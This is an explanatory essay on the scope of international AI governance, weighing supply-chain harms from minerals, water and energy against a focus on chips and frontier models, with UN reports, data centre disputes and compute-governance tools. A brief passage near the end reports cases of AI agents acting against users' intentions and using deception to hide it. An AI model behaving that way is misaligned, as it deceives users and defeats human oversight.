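# Should international AI governance cover the whole supply chain, from minerals and water to energy?

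## The AI supply chain and the UN advisory body's reports

International AI governance means the rules, agreements and institutions that governments use to try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. People disagree about how much it should cover. An AI model is software, but making and running one takes minerals, chips, data centres, electricity, water, data and human labour. These inputs and the models make up the AI supply chain.

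Environmental groups and many organisations from the Global South (roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) want international governance to have a wide scope, covering the whole supply chain and its environmental and social effects. Many people who work on severe risks from AI prefer a narrow scope that concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on compute, the computing power that trains and runs them. Even the narrow scope includes part of the supply chain, because compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

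Much of the argument has taken place at the United Nations (UN). The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024. The UN has since acted on two of the body's proposals by creating a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

### From mine to model

The chain starts with critical minerals, which governments class as economically important and at risk of short supply. Copper carries power through the grid and the data centre. Cobalt goes into backup batteries, gallium into some semiconductors, and rare earths into the magnets of hard drives and cooling fans. Chile mines more copper than any other country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and China mines most of the world's rare earths.

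Refining, which separates the metal from the ore, is even more concentrated. China refines most of the world's cobalt and rare earths and produces nearly all new gallium, so a country can own the ore and still depend on China for usable metal. Refining uses heat, acids and a lot of energy, and it leaves toxic waste.

Chip factories then build circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, using large amounts of electricity and very pure water. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells.

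In a data centre, the finished chips turn electricity into computation and heat. Many operators remove the heat by evaporating water. This counts as water consumption, which is water taken and not returned to its source, while water withdrawal is all the water taken. According to the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, two countries account for half of the world's largest data centres, and none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models is in a developing country. But the first figure comes from a 2021 publication, and the second is based on a ranking of supercomputers, which the body itself called a proxy because most such machines lack the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which AI developers rely.

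Developers use those chips to train models on large collections of text, images and other data, which people often have to label by hand. Training is expensive. The advisory body knew of one newcomer, a company in the Global South, that had paid $70 million for a single three-month run on rented GPUs. Each use of the trained model takes additional electricity and water, and worn-out equipment becomes electronic waste.

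### The interim report and the replies to it

The Secretary-General convened the advisory body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, by the United Nations' count. The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) launched its interim report on 21 December. The report centred on seven functions for international governance, including scanning for new risks and helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent.

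*Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, already covered parts of the supply chain. The members noted a global shortage of GPUs and wrote that many countries lacked the reliable electricity a digital economy needs. They acknowledged that some AI development relied on cheap and exploitable labour in the Global South. They raised energy and water use at the very end of a box about how AI could help with climate change, writing that "we also need to keep an eye on" it. They mostly treated physical inputs as things that poor countries lacked, and much less as sources of harm.

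The UN AI Advisory Body asked for comments and, by its own count, received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals.

Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights organisation, made the fullest case for the wide scope. It argued that some countries enjoy the applications of AI while others get the electronic waste, the precarious data-labelling work and the "predatory mining", sometimes with child labour. It asked for global commitments and agreed oversight, with certification as one possible tool, so that producers would respect environmental and labour law throughout the production chain. It added that national regulators have trouble finding out whether a supplier several borders away obeys these laws, and that the UN could help to supply that information.

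In the same submission, Derechos Digitales insisted that states keep their sovereign power to regulate AI as they see fit, and it warned that a standard global template for human rights impact assessments could miss local concerns and lower standards. That position is in tension with overseeing a whole production chain, which requires some common rules. The organisation did not settle how far those rules could go before they limited states' freedom to regulate.

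AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, replied more angrily in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024). It objected that AI consumes "huge amounts of energy, water and rare earth minerals" but had not delivered its promised help with the climate. It wanted anyone adopting an AI system to ask first whether a simpler and more energy-efficient tool would do. It called the interim report's proposed functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because, by its count, six of the seven were observation, soft law or self-regulation. AlgorithmWatch accepted that a binding global treaty might not be feasible, and instead asked the body to analyse existing binding laws and draft guidelines for other countries to copy them.

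AlgorithmWatch also criticized what it called the "existential threat" rhetoric of the interim report. It said that talk of future catastrophe distracts from existing problems, and that people who reason this way could excuse present harms for the sake of a greater good later. It argued that governments should deal with known harms before turning to unknowable ones.

Not all civil society groups raised the issue of resources. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, wrote at length about gender, accountability and concentrated corporate power, but its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) does not cover minerals, water or energy. APC did ask for precaution and for a halt to risky development beyond a threshold set in advance, a demand that frontier-safety advocates also make.

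On the other side, seventeen researchers signed the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* in their own names. Twelve of them worked at the institute, an Oxford research centre for philosophy and economics. The researchers thought the interim report had said too little about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad and as irreversible. They argued, roughly, that many experts and leading laboratories take this risk seriously, despite disagreeing about its probability. They also argued that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when damage would be grave and permanent, a principle they took from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a founding text of international environmental law. They concluded that governments should act early on this risk, and more cautiously than they need to on harms they can repair.

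They also wanted states to agree in advance how to respond if AI developers crossed certain thresholds of capability or compute. One possible measure they listed was "strict international oversight of supply chains". An individual safety advocate went further and proposed a global authority that would track the compute supply chain and advances in algorithms, and regulate access to prevent monopoly.

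Both camps therefore asked for some supervision of the supply chain, but at different stages and for different reasons. Derechos Digitales wanted to protect miners, data workers and the places they live in. The safety advocates wanted to see who was gaining the means to build dangerous systems. Their disagreement over which harms should come first is harder to resolve. AlgorithmWatch ranked harms by whether they are already happening, while the Global Priorities Institute researchers ranked them by whether anyone could undo them. Neither ranking refutes the other, and both sides' submissions offered weak evidence. The two digital rights groups put no figures on the environmental damage, and the researchers relied on expert opinion.

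### What the final report took up

The advisory body made seven recommendations in September 2024: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and shared computing, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

| Request in 2024 | Outcome in the final report |
|---|---|
| Environmental and labour law through the whole chain (Derechos Digitales) | A call for decent work along the AI value chain, in a box on the economy; no legal mechanism |
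| Certification, and UN help in tracing compliance (Derechos Digitales) | A standards exchange, with no certification and no tracing of suppliers |
| A clear focus on binding law (AlgorithmWatch) | Mostly voluntary cooperation; support for a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| A halt to development beyond a set threshold (APC) | Risk thresholds as an early topic for discussion; "red lines" as a possible later step |
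| Extended treatment of existential risk, and an expert session on it (Global Priorities Institute) | A passage on what might justify a stronger agency; no session |

The environment had an expert session on 20 May 2024 and several mentions in the final report. In paragraph 42, the UN AI Advisory Body gave the global sourcing of AI's raw materials, "from critical minerals to training data", as a reason global governance was needed. It added in the next paragraph that no single country can easily deal with problems along the cross-border supply chains of computing infrastructure, data and energy. Box 4, a list of risks, includes excessive consumption of energy, water and materials, including rare minerals. The interim report had an earlier version of that box, so the consultation may have had little to do with it.

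Despite this diagnosis, none of the seven recommendations is devoted to minerals, energy or water. The members came closest in paragraph 115, where they called it a crucial point that there were "few agreed standards concerning energy consumption and AI". The exchange they proposed would look for such gaps. Two paragraphs later, however, they ruled out the UN writing its own standards and said it would act as a clearing house for those written by other organisations.

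The other mentions are less substantial. The members suggested that the dialogue might discuss how to "minimize climate impact", and they conceded that AI could make climate change worse. They noted that poor countries need reliable electricity before they can run data centres. They also cited the rising amount of energy needed for training as a reason for countries to share computers, but this is an argument about efficiency. In a footnote they named sixteen UN bodies and programmes that could contribute to the dialogue, but not the UN Environment Programme.

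General caution explains some of this. The members wrote that governments did not much want an expensive new organisation, and that the members themselves had proposed only what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. But they still proposed a framework for data, and a network and a fund to widen access to compute. Data and compute are also parts of the supply chain. In effect, the body recommended help for countries that want more of AI's inputs, but nothing comparable for the places that bear the burden of producing them.

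Paragraph 105 is the most direct obstacle to a wide scope. In it, the body called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states have diverging interests and priorities. It did not say which aspects to leave out, and the sentence could equally be used to argue against international control of frontier models.

On stronger institutions, however, the members leaned towards the narrow scope. They declined to recommend an international AI agency for now. In paragraph 207 they listed what might change that: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The list does not include water use or mining damage. The proposed AI office's work on the dialogue would also have started with risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

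The body's own survey does not explain that choice. In May 2024 its staff polled 348 experts from 68 countries about harms over the following 18 months. About 55 per cent were concerned or very concerned about environmental harms, compared with 42 per cent for unintended autonomous actions by AI systems. The 18-month horizon favours harms already under way, and the invitations went largely through the body's own networks, so the poll is weak evidence about long-term risk.

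The poll is more useful for comparing what worries Western and non-Western experts. On a five-point scale, experts from outside the UN's Western group of countries were barely more worried about the environment than Western experts were (3.57 against 3.51). They were also more worried about autonomous AI, by a much wider margin (3.28 against 2.95). The organisations that campaign for the wide scope may well represent the communities they speak for, but the poll doesn't support the idea that only rich countries are preoccupied with loss of control.

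### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The first two recommendations, for a panel and a dialogue, moved fastest. The UN AI Advisory Body's timeline ended with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that heads of state adopted by consensus on 22 September 2024. In it, they committed to both, and the General Assembly set the terms in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

The advisory body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 experts who would publish an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on emerging issues. The Assembly then created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and produce an annual summary report meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

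That report goes to the Global Dialogue. The body had wanted meetings twice a year, at which governments would compare their approaches and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. The Assembly chose one meeting a year, open to governments and other stakeholders, starting in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's topics include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, and AI's social and economic implications.

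Military AI is outside the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue, and neither can bind a government or a company. The resolution does not limit them to frontier models. The panel's members may study the electricity or water that AI uses if they judge it important enough, and campaigners for governing the whole supply chain were free to raise mining at the Dialogue, as several did in their submissions for Geneva.

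## The case for governing minerals, water and energy

Supporters of a wide scope argue that states need common rules for AI's whole supply chain. People who live near mines, power stations and data centres can lose water, land and clean air, while most of the money and strategic advantage goes to the countries and companies that own the models. The chain crosses many borders, so no single government can regulate all of it, and a government that tightens its own rules may lose investment to another country.

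Two coalitions of civil society groups from the Global South made this argument to the 2026 Global Dialogue. In a written submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance complained that the world treats Southern countries mainly as sources of "data extraction, raw materials, energy, water, land, and precarized labor". It wanted governments to look past "AI safety" to harms already under way. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum attacked the economics of AI more broadly, blaming trade, tax and patent rules as well as technology companies.

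There is good evidence that the benefits are concentrated. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, reports that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, and that over 90 per cent of these centres are in the United States and China.

The harms from mining and dumped electronic waste fall heavily on poorer countries. But nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, with Germany and the United Kingdom next, and Aczel and colleagues accept that countries with little digital infrastructure feel few local effects from running AI. The North–South version of the argument therefore fits minerals and waste much better than cooling water or electricity, where the people harmed may live in a rich country, a few kilometres from the servers.

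The claim that no single state can regulate the chain is also too broad. A state can refuse a permit for a mine or data centre on its own territory, and a state with a large market can set conditions on imports. It is much harder for a state to inspect a supplier abroad, or to stop a project it has refused from moving somewhere with weaker rules.

### What the coalitions asked for in Geneva

Most of the proposals depend on comparable measurement. If one company counts only the water that evaporates at its own site and another adds the water used to generate its electricity, nobody can compare their figures. Five civil society coalitions, including the two above, asked for internationally comparable standards in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which they wrote after the Dialogue.

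They also wanted companies to publish the results. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes mandatory environmental reporting for AI companies, and Derechos Digitales' *Intervention* at the Dialogue extended the duty to effects along the supply chain. Both organisations cited the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty that gives people rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and a remedy in court. The Global Digital Justice Forum preferred the Aarhus Convention, an older treaty that began in Europe and grants similar rights.

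An impact assessment before construction or release would require a company to work out who might be harmed, consult them and change its plans if necessary. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked for an independent mechanism to assess "high-risk AI systems" in advance, with audits along the supply chain after deployment. The advance assessment would not cover a copper mine, because a mine is not an AI system. The joint read-out is broader and calls for mandatory environmental and human rights assessments across the whole value chain, with affected communities taking part.

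The Forum and the read-out both called for precaution as the baseline, the same principle that Global Priorities Institute researchers applied to extinction risk in 2024. Precaution suits an aquifer that may never refill, but it adds less when the harm is daily water use, which a regulator can measure and limit.

The Global Digital Justice Forum asked states to cooperate on liability rules that would hold companies responsible when many firms share a supply chain. The Forum and the Global South Alliance were more specific in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), released three days before the Dialogue. They wanted states to adopt without delay the proposed UN treaty on human rights abuses by corporations and to make sure it covers AI value chains, according to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). States have been negotiating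 that treaty since 2014.

The Global Digital JusticeForum made the most ambitious request, which was to make "common but differentiated responsibilities" a ground norm of AI governance. The phrase comes from the climate agreements of 1992. It means that every state shares the duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem and can better afford to solve it must do more. For AI, the coalitions wanted rich countries to support computing and training in the South.

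The coalitions do not say which countries would owe what. The climate convention did so by listing countries in annexes, and governments have argued ever since about whether China's place on those lists still makes sense. The problem would be worse for AI, since China counts as a developing country at the UN and is also one of the two countries with nearly all the specialised computing. The coalitions also want a publicly funded network of AI research centres in the South, which would itself need electricity, water and chips. They answer that Southern AI should be frugal, with smaller models built for local needs, but they do not estimate how much of these resources that would save.

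### What the Dialogue did with the environment

More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The title of the session on AI's implications listed several kinds, from social and economic to linguistic and technical. The UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer opened the session by pointing out that the list left out the environment, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. She asked for shared methods of measurement, from critical minerals to electronic waste, and hoped to see the environment "named clearly on the agenda" the next year.

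Other speakers did discuss it. Gabon's digital minister, who co-chaired the session, said that rich countries could not keep building AI the way they do now and that poorer countries could not even try to. One question for the panel was how to measure, disclose and reduce AI's use of energy and water.

The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue then listed four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise and wide-ranging implications, the divide in capacity between countries, human rights (especially children's), and international cooperation (UN ODET, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). AI's environmental footprint is not among them, and "sustainable development" appears only as something that AI might help with. The omission doesn't prove indifference, since a list of convergence also leaves out whatever governments dispute. But it was avoidable, because a year earlier the co-chairs of a separate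 dialogue run by the UN's telecommunications agency had included energy, water and resource demands in their summary (ITU, 2025).

The five coalitions now want the footprint to be a priority for the second Dialogue, in May 2027. Even if they succeed, the Dialogue can't bind anyone, as the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* points out.

### The UN University's estimates for 2030

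A month before the Dialogue, Aczel and colleagues published new figures that campaigners could use, estimating the carbon, water and land footprints of generating electricity for data centres. They multiplied data centres' electricity use in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projection for 2030, by the world average footprints per unit of electricity.

| | All data centres, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI only, 2030 |
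|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 448 | 945 | 378 |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent (million tonnes) | 189 | 399 | 158 |
| Water for generation (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Land (square kilometres) | 6,900 | 14,500 | 5,700 |
| People whose basic water needs this would meet | 620 million | 1.3 billion | 500 million |

The total of 9.32 trillion litres works out to about 9.9 litres for each of the 945 billion kilowatt-hours (945 terawatt-hours). The researchers put a person's basic domestic needs at 20 litres a day, or 7,300 litres a year. At that rate, the water would serve just under 1.3 billion people, roughly the population of Sub-Saharan Africa. Twenty litres is a bare minimum, however, and at 100 litres a day the same water would serve about 255 million.

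All of those 9.9 litres come from power generation, because Aczel and colleagues left direct cooling and mining out of their calculation. The distinction matters because a data centre's cooling tower evaporates water from the local supply, while the water used to generate its electricity may come from a river hundreds of kilometres away. A large part of the world average for electricity comes from hydropower reservoirs and bioenergy crops. Water evaporates from reservoirs whether or not a data centre buys the power, and many reservoirs also serve farms and towns.

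Using the world average probably makes the total too high as well. The researchers put the water footprint of American electricity at least 43 per cent below that average. If half of the electricity in 2030 came from the American grid and the rest matched the average, the total would fall to about 7.3 trillion litres. The researchers also used the same factors for 2030 as for 2025, which assumes that the world's power stations don't change. But the total leaves out cooling, mining and chip-making, which makes it too low. Although it gives a reasonable indication of scale, it is a poor guide to how much water any particular town will lose.

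The researchers estimate that AI used about 20 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025, and they use a projection of 40 per cent for 2030. The headline of the press release, republished as UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), nevertheless attributes the water use of all data centres to AI, which overstates AI's water use by a factor of two and a half.

The more useful finding for governance is that carbon, water and land footprints can move in opposite directions. Brazil's electricity, mostly from dams, produces 77 per cent less carbon than the world average but has nearly three times the water and land footprint. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon by 72 per cent on average but increases water use more than thirtyfold. Later in June, the UN Secretary-General asked AI companies to disclose their full environmental costs and run all data centres on renewable power by 2030, as The Straits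 Times reported in *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026). Meeting that target with dams or bioenergy could make water shortages worse, which is a good argument for reporting all three footprints together.

### Four disputes over data centres

Global totals can't settle whether local and national law is enough. Four well-known disputes are more help.

| Place | Plan and figures | Who decided | What changed |
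|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos, Chile | Google planned a $200 million data centre that could draw 169 litres of groundwater a second | Environmental authorities approved it in 2020; a Santiago environmental court partly reversed the permit in February 2024 | Google said in September 2024 that it would start again with air cooling |
| Canelones, Uruguay | Google's first design needed 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day | The environment ministry approved a revised design | Google switched to air cooling and began building in 2024 |
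| Querétaro, Mexico | Several companies are building in a state with long droughts; nobody has published a reliable total for water | Federal officials grant water rights, and the state government courts investors | Building continued, with a further $4.8 billion project announced in 2025 |
| Dublin, Ireland | Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2023 | The grid operator, EirGrid, paused approvals of new connections around Dublin until 2028 | In December 2025 the energy regulator set terms for new connections, including generation or storage on site or nearby |

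National law worked in Chile, but slowly. The court wanted the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer, and Google gave up a design that could have taken about 14.6 million litres of water a day. Ireland also managed without international help, but only after data centres were using more electricity than all its urban households.

Uruguay's experience is a better argument for disclosure rules. The public learned how much water Google wanted for its planned data centre only after Daniel Pena, a researcher in Montevideo, went to court for the figure. By the time protests grew in 2023, a drought had made the capital's tap water unsafe to drink. The data centre had not been built, so it played no part in the shortage, but people had good reason to ask who would get the water in the next drought.

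The situation in Querétaro is the least resolved. Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute told a 2025 panel that data centres in Mexico take water around the clock while nearby communities have their supply rationed, according to Digital Watch's summary, *WS #466 AI at a Crossroads Between Sovereignty and Sustainability* (2025). Without figures for each site, outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortage is due to data centres and how much to farms, factories and drought.

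Forecasts of water use can also be badly wrong. Aczel and colleagues cite a Microsoft complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands that used about 84 million litres in 2021, which they describe as a drought year. Earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million litres. A one-off assessment before construction would have missed this, so there is a case for measuring water use every year.

So national law can stop or change a building, if residents know enough to object and have a court that will hear them. Chile, Uruguay and Mexico had all joined the Escazú Agreement, which suggests that a treaty right to information still has to be enforced. The changes also moved some of the burden from the local aquifer to wherever the power comes from, because air cooling generally uses more electricity. National regulators rarely track this shift. A common reporting standard would help with that and would have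 made Pena's lawsuit unnecessary, but it would not have given Ireland more grid capacity.

### Minerals

The UN already has principles for mining, though they came from outside AI policy. In 2024 the Secretary-General convened a panel of governments, industry and civil society on the minerals needed for clean energy, many of which also go into data centres. That September the panel published seven voluntary principles covering human rights, environmental protection, justice and equity, a fair share of the benefits for producing countries, responsible trade and investment, transparency, and international cooperation. It also recommended a global system for tracing minerals from the mine onwards and a fund to clean up abandoned mines.

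Governments have done little to make any of this binding. At the UN climate summit in November 2025, negotiators dropped a passage on the risks of mining these minerals. The next month, the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on minerals and metals that provides for cooperation and discussion rather than the binding agreement Colombia had wanted. In their joint statement of July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance again listed critical minerals among the resources the AI industry takes from the South. The co-chairs of the Dialogue did not include minerals in their areas of convergence.

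Critics of a wide scope can reasonably ask how much of this mining is due to AI. The IEA estimates that data centres will account for about 2 per cent of world copper demand and about a tenth of gallium demand in 2030. AI is only part of what data centres do, and cables, cars and buildings use far more copper. Smelters also mix ore from many mines, so it is very hard to trace the metal in a given server to a particular mine. Aczel and colleagues caption a photograph of small-scale miners in the Congo as showing the extraction of copper used in AI servers, but they give no evidence that the copper ends up in those servers.

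Supporters can reply that responsibility need not depend on market share. Due diligence rules require a company to look for abuses among its suppliers whether it buys a tenth of the world's output or a thousandth. This is a fair argument about companies' duties but a weaker one about which institution should write them, because a rule that covered only the 2 per cent of copper used for AI would let the same mine sell the rest on the old terms. For copper and cobalt, a general mining rule would protect far more people, while gallium is a better candidate for attention from AI policymakers.

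### AI governance or environmental law

The same reasoning applies to water and power. A data centre that streams films takes as much water from a river as one that trains models, and water authorities, grid operators and environmental courts already have the powers and local knowledge to deal with both. The campaigners largely agree. The Global Network Initiative's read-out warns against "siloed AI-specific mechanisms" and asks for coordination with bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to which Derechos Digitales added the International Labour Organization. However, neither body can fine a company or close a mine, and the climate panel only assesses research.

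Environmental regulators lack information that only AI companies hold. A meter can show how much electricity a building uses, but not how much went to AI, which models used it or whether a smaller model would have done the job. OpenAI had published no figure for the energy used to train GPT-4, so Aczel and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours. An international AI body could set a standard for reporting energy and water use by model and by site, and leave limits, permits and penalties to environmental and mining authorities. The coalitions asked for much more, but reporting is the part of their programme that environmental law cannot easily supply by itself.

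## The case for concentrating on chips and frontier models

Frontier-safety researchers also want records from data centres, mainly to learn who is training the most capable models. Their reasoning draws heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper compares compute with the other things a developer needs, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, and concludes that governments can regulate AI most effectively through compute.

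The researchers gave four reasons for focusing on compute. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. They cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, unlike code, such as the encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. They include TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs at the time.

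A government could instead regulate how people use finished models, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues thought such rules were necessary but not enough for the worst risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so anyone who steals or downloads a dangerous model can use it without regulators seeing. States control the ingredients of chemical and nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

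### Four tools for governing compute

An international chip registry would record who owns each high-end chip. Makers would log every sale and owners would report resales, so authorities could see when somebody had gathered enough chips for a large training run. No such registry exists. The nearest substitute is a set of public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) draws on them when it states that five US companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. These estimates work for big companies but are much less useful for finding smuggled chips.

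A reporting threshold requires the developer, or the cloud company renting out the chips, to tell a regulator when a training run passes a set number of arithmetical operations. Lawmakers have taken this tool further than any other. The European Union has applied a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since August 2025, and California wrote 10²⁶ into a law the same year. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, goes beyond counting operations in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It wants frontier developers to file data on what their systems can do and how autonomously they act, much as companies file accounts.

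Location checks would keep a registry accurate when owners move their chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, and a disconnected chip doesn't reply. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported advanced chips.

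Verification between states is the hardest of the four. Each government would have to convince its rivals that it was not hiding a training run, without revealing commercial or military secrets. CFG proposes chips that keep tamper-evident records of training, which neutral verifiers could read. It compares this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The comparison is imperfect because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at them.

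Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that some compute-governance ideas still needed fundamental research, and they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. Even so, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal from September 2025, asked governments to reach a verifiable agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by early December.

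### A worked example

To estimate how much of AI's environmental footprint such rules would cover, suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. The chip figures are illustrative, and the power figure includes each chip's share of cooling and other equipment.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days |
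| Number of chips | 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days | About 29,000 |
| Power | 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts | About 40 megawatts |
| Electricity | 40 megawatts × 2,400 hours | About 97 gigawatt-hours |
| Share of data-centre electricity in 2030 | 97 gigawatt-hours ÷ 945 terawatt-hours | About 0.01 per cent |

Even a hundred such runs in a year would use only about 1 per cent of the electricity projected for all data centres in 2030. Most of the rest would go to smaller models, experiments, answering users and computing unrelated to AI. A rule aimed at the largest training runs would therefore miss nearly all the environmental load.

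The records could still serve both purposes. At these speeds, a chip performs about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule of electricity, so the meter reading puts a rough ceiling on how much a site can have computed. If a developer declared a run of 10²⁵ operations at a site that had used 97 gigawatt-hours, it would have to explain what the other nine-tenths of the electricity was for. An environmental regulator could use the same reading to estimate carbon emissions.

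The two regulators would need different data, however. Annual totals for power and water are enough for many environmental purposes, and the public can see them. A safety inspector would want chip counts and hourly readings, which companies and governments have reasons to keep secret. A 40-megawatt run would fit into less than half of a 100-megawatt data centre, alongside ordinary work, so satellite pictures would not reveal it.

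### Safety groups at the Global Dialogue

Neither CFG nor the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked the 2026 Dialogue to leave the environment out. CFG called on the Dialogue to treat the concentration of compute as something to govern. It also listed AI's energy and water budgets as another important issue, but gave them only two sentences. The Future of Life Institute's paper, a briefing for delegations, made no policy demands. It mostly covers capabilities, misuse and inequality, but includes a forecast that air pollution from AI computing will cause 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States.

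Two organisations can't speak for the whole field, but the more open resistance came from people who wanted less attention to frontier risk. CCG, an Indian research centre, and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Joanna Bryson (2026), a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, wanted "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat, and asked governments to treat AI as a product whose makers are liable for it.

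Some rights groups also favour a tight agenda. The *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), from Global Partners Digital and five other organisations, sets out a focused roadmap because its signatories feared "another diffuse forum".

### Severity, verification and dilution

The argument from severity has gained official support since the Global Priorities Institute researchers made it in 2024. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 of "catastrophic harm" from AI acting unprompted or from people misusing it. The Future of Life Institute's fact sheet cites 44 documented cases of AI agents acting against a user's intention, and in 25 of them, the agent used deception to hide what it did. These cases show that the behaviour occurs, but they provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

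Frontier AI risks differ from harms elsewhere in the supply chain in their possible scale, since the worst outcomes would reach people everywhere. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely those outcomes are, which nobody knows how to measure well. Irreversibility is a less clear distinction. Nobody can recall a stolen model once copies have spread, whereas Google could redesign its data centre in Chile, but an emptied aquifer may not refill either.

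Ease of verification is a good reason to focus governance on chips rather than minerals. A chip can carry a serial number from the factory to the scrapyard, while copper from many mines ends up in the same smelter. But an ordinary meter can measure water and electricity, so ease of verification is not a reason to choose chips over them.

The third argument is that a broad agenda dilutes work on safety. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. They wrote that no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems, and that adding topics such as misinformation would bring in more companies and draw the summits into wider social disputes. They proposed one track in which the leading companies and countries with advanced AI would discuss how to govern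 it, and another in which a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest.

As evidence for a clear scope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It is an odd example to use for limiting governance to chips and frontier models, because it addressed an environmental problem by restricting production and trade. It supports precise agreements in general, but a treaty that only required data centres to report their water use would be just as precise.

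### The Paris summit

France's AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 combined the two agendas in one programme. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *France's AI Action Summit* that the summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries.

The main environmental result was the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, led by France and two UN agencies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The partners promised dialogue and joint projects but set no limits on power or water use. Nvidia joined, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are not on the list of founding members.

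The summit's declaration contained little on either subject. The signatories made sustainability one of six priorities and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, but they did not mention minerals or water. On safety, they commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies made there. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories.

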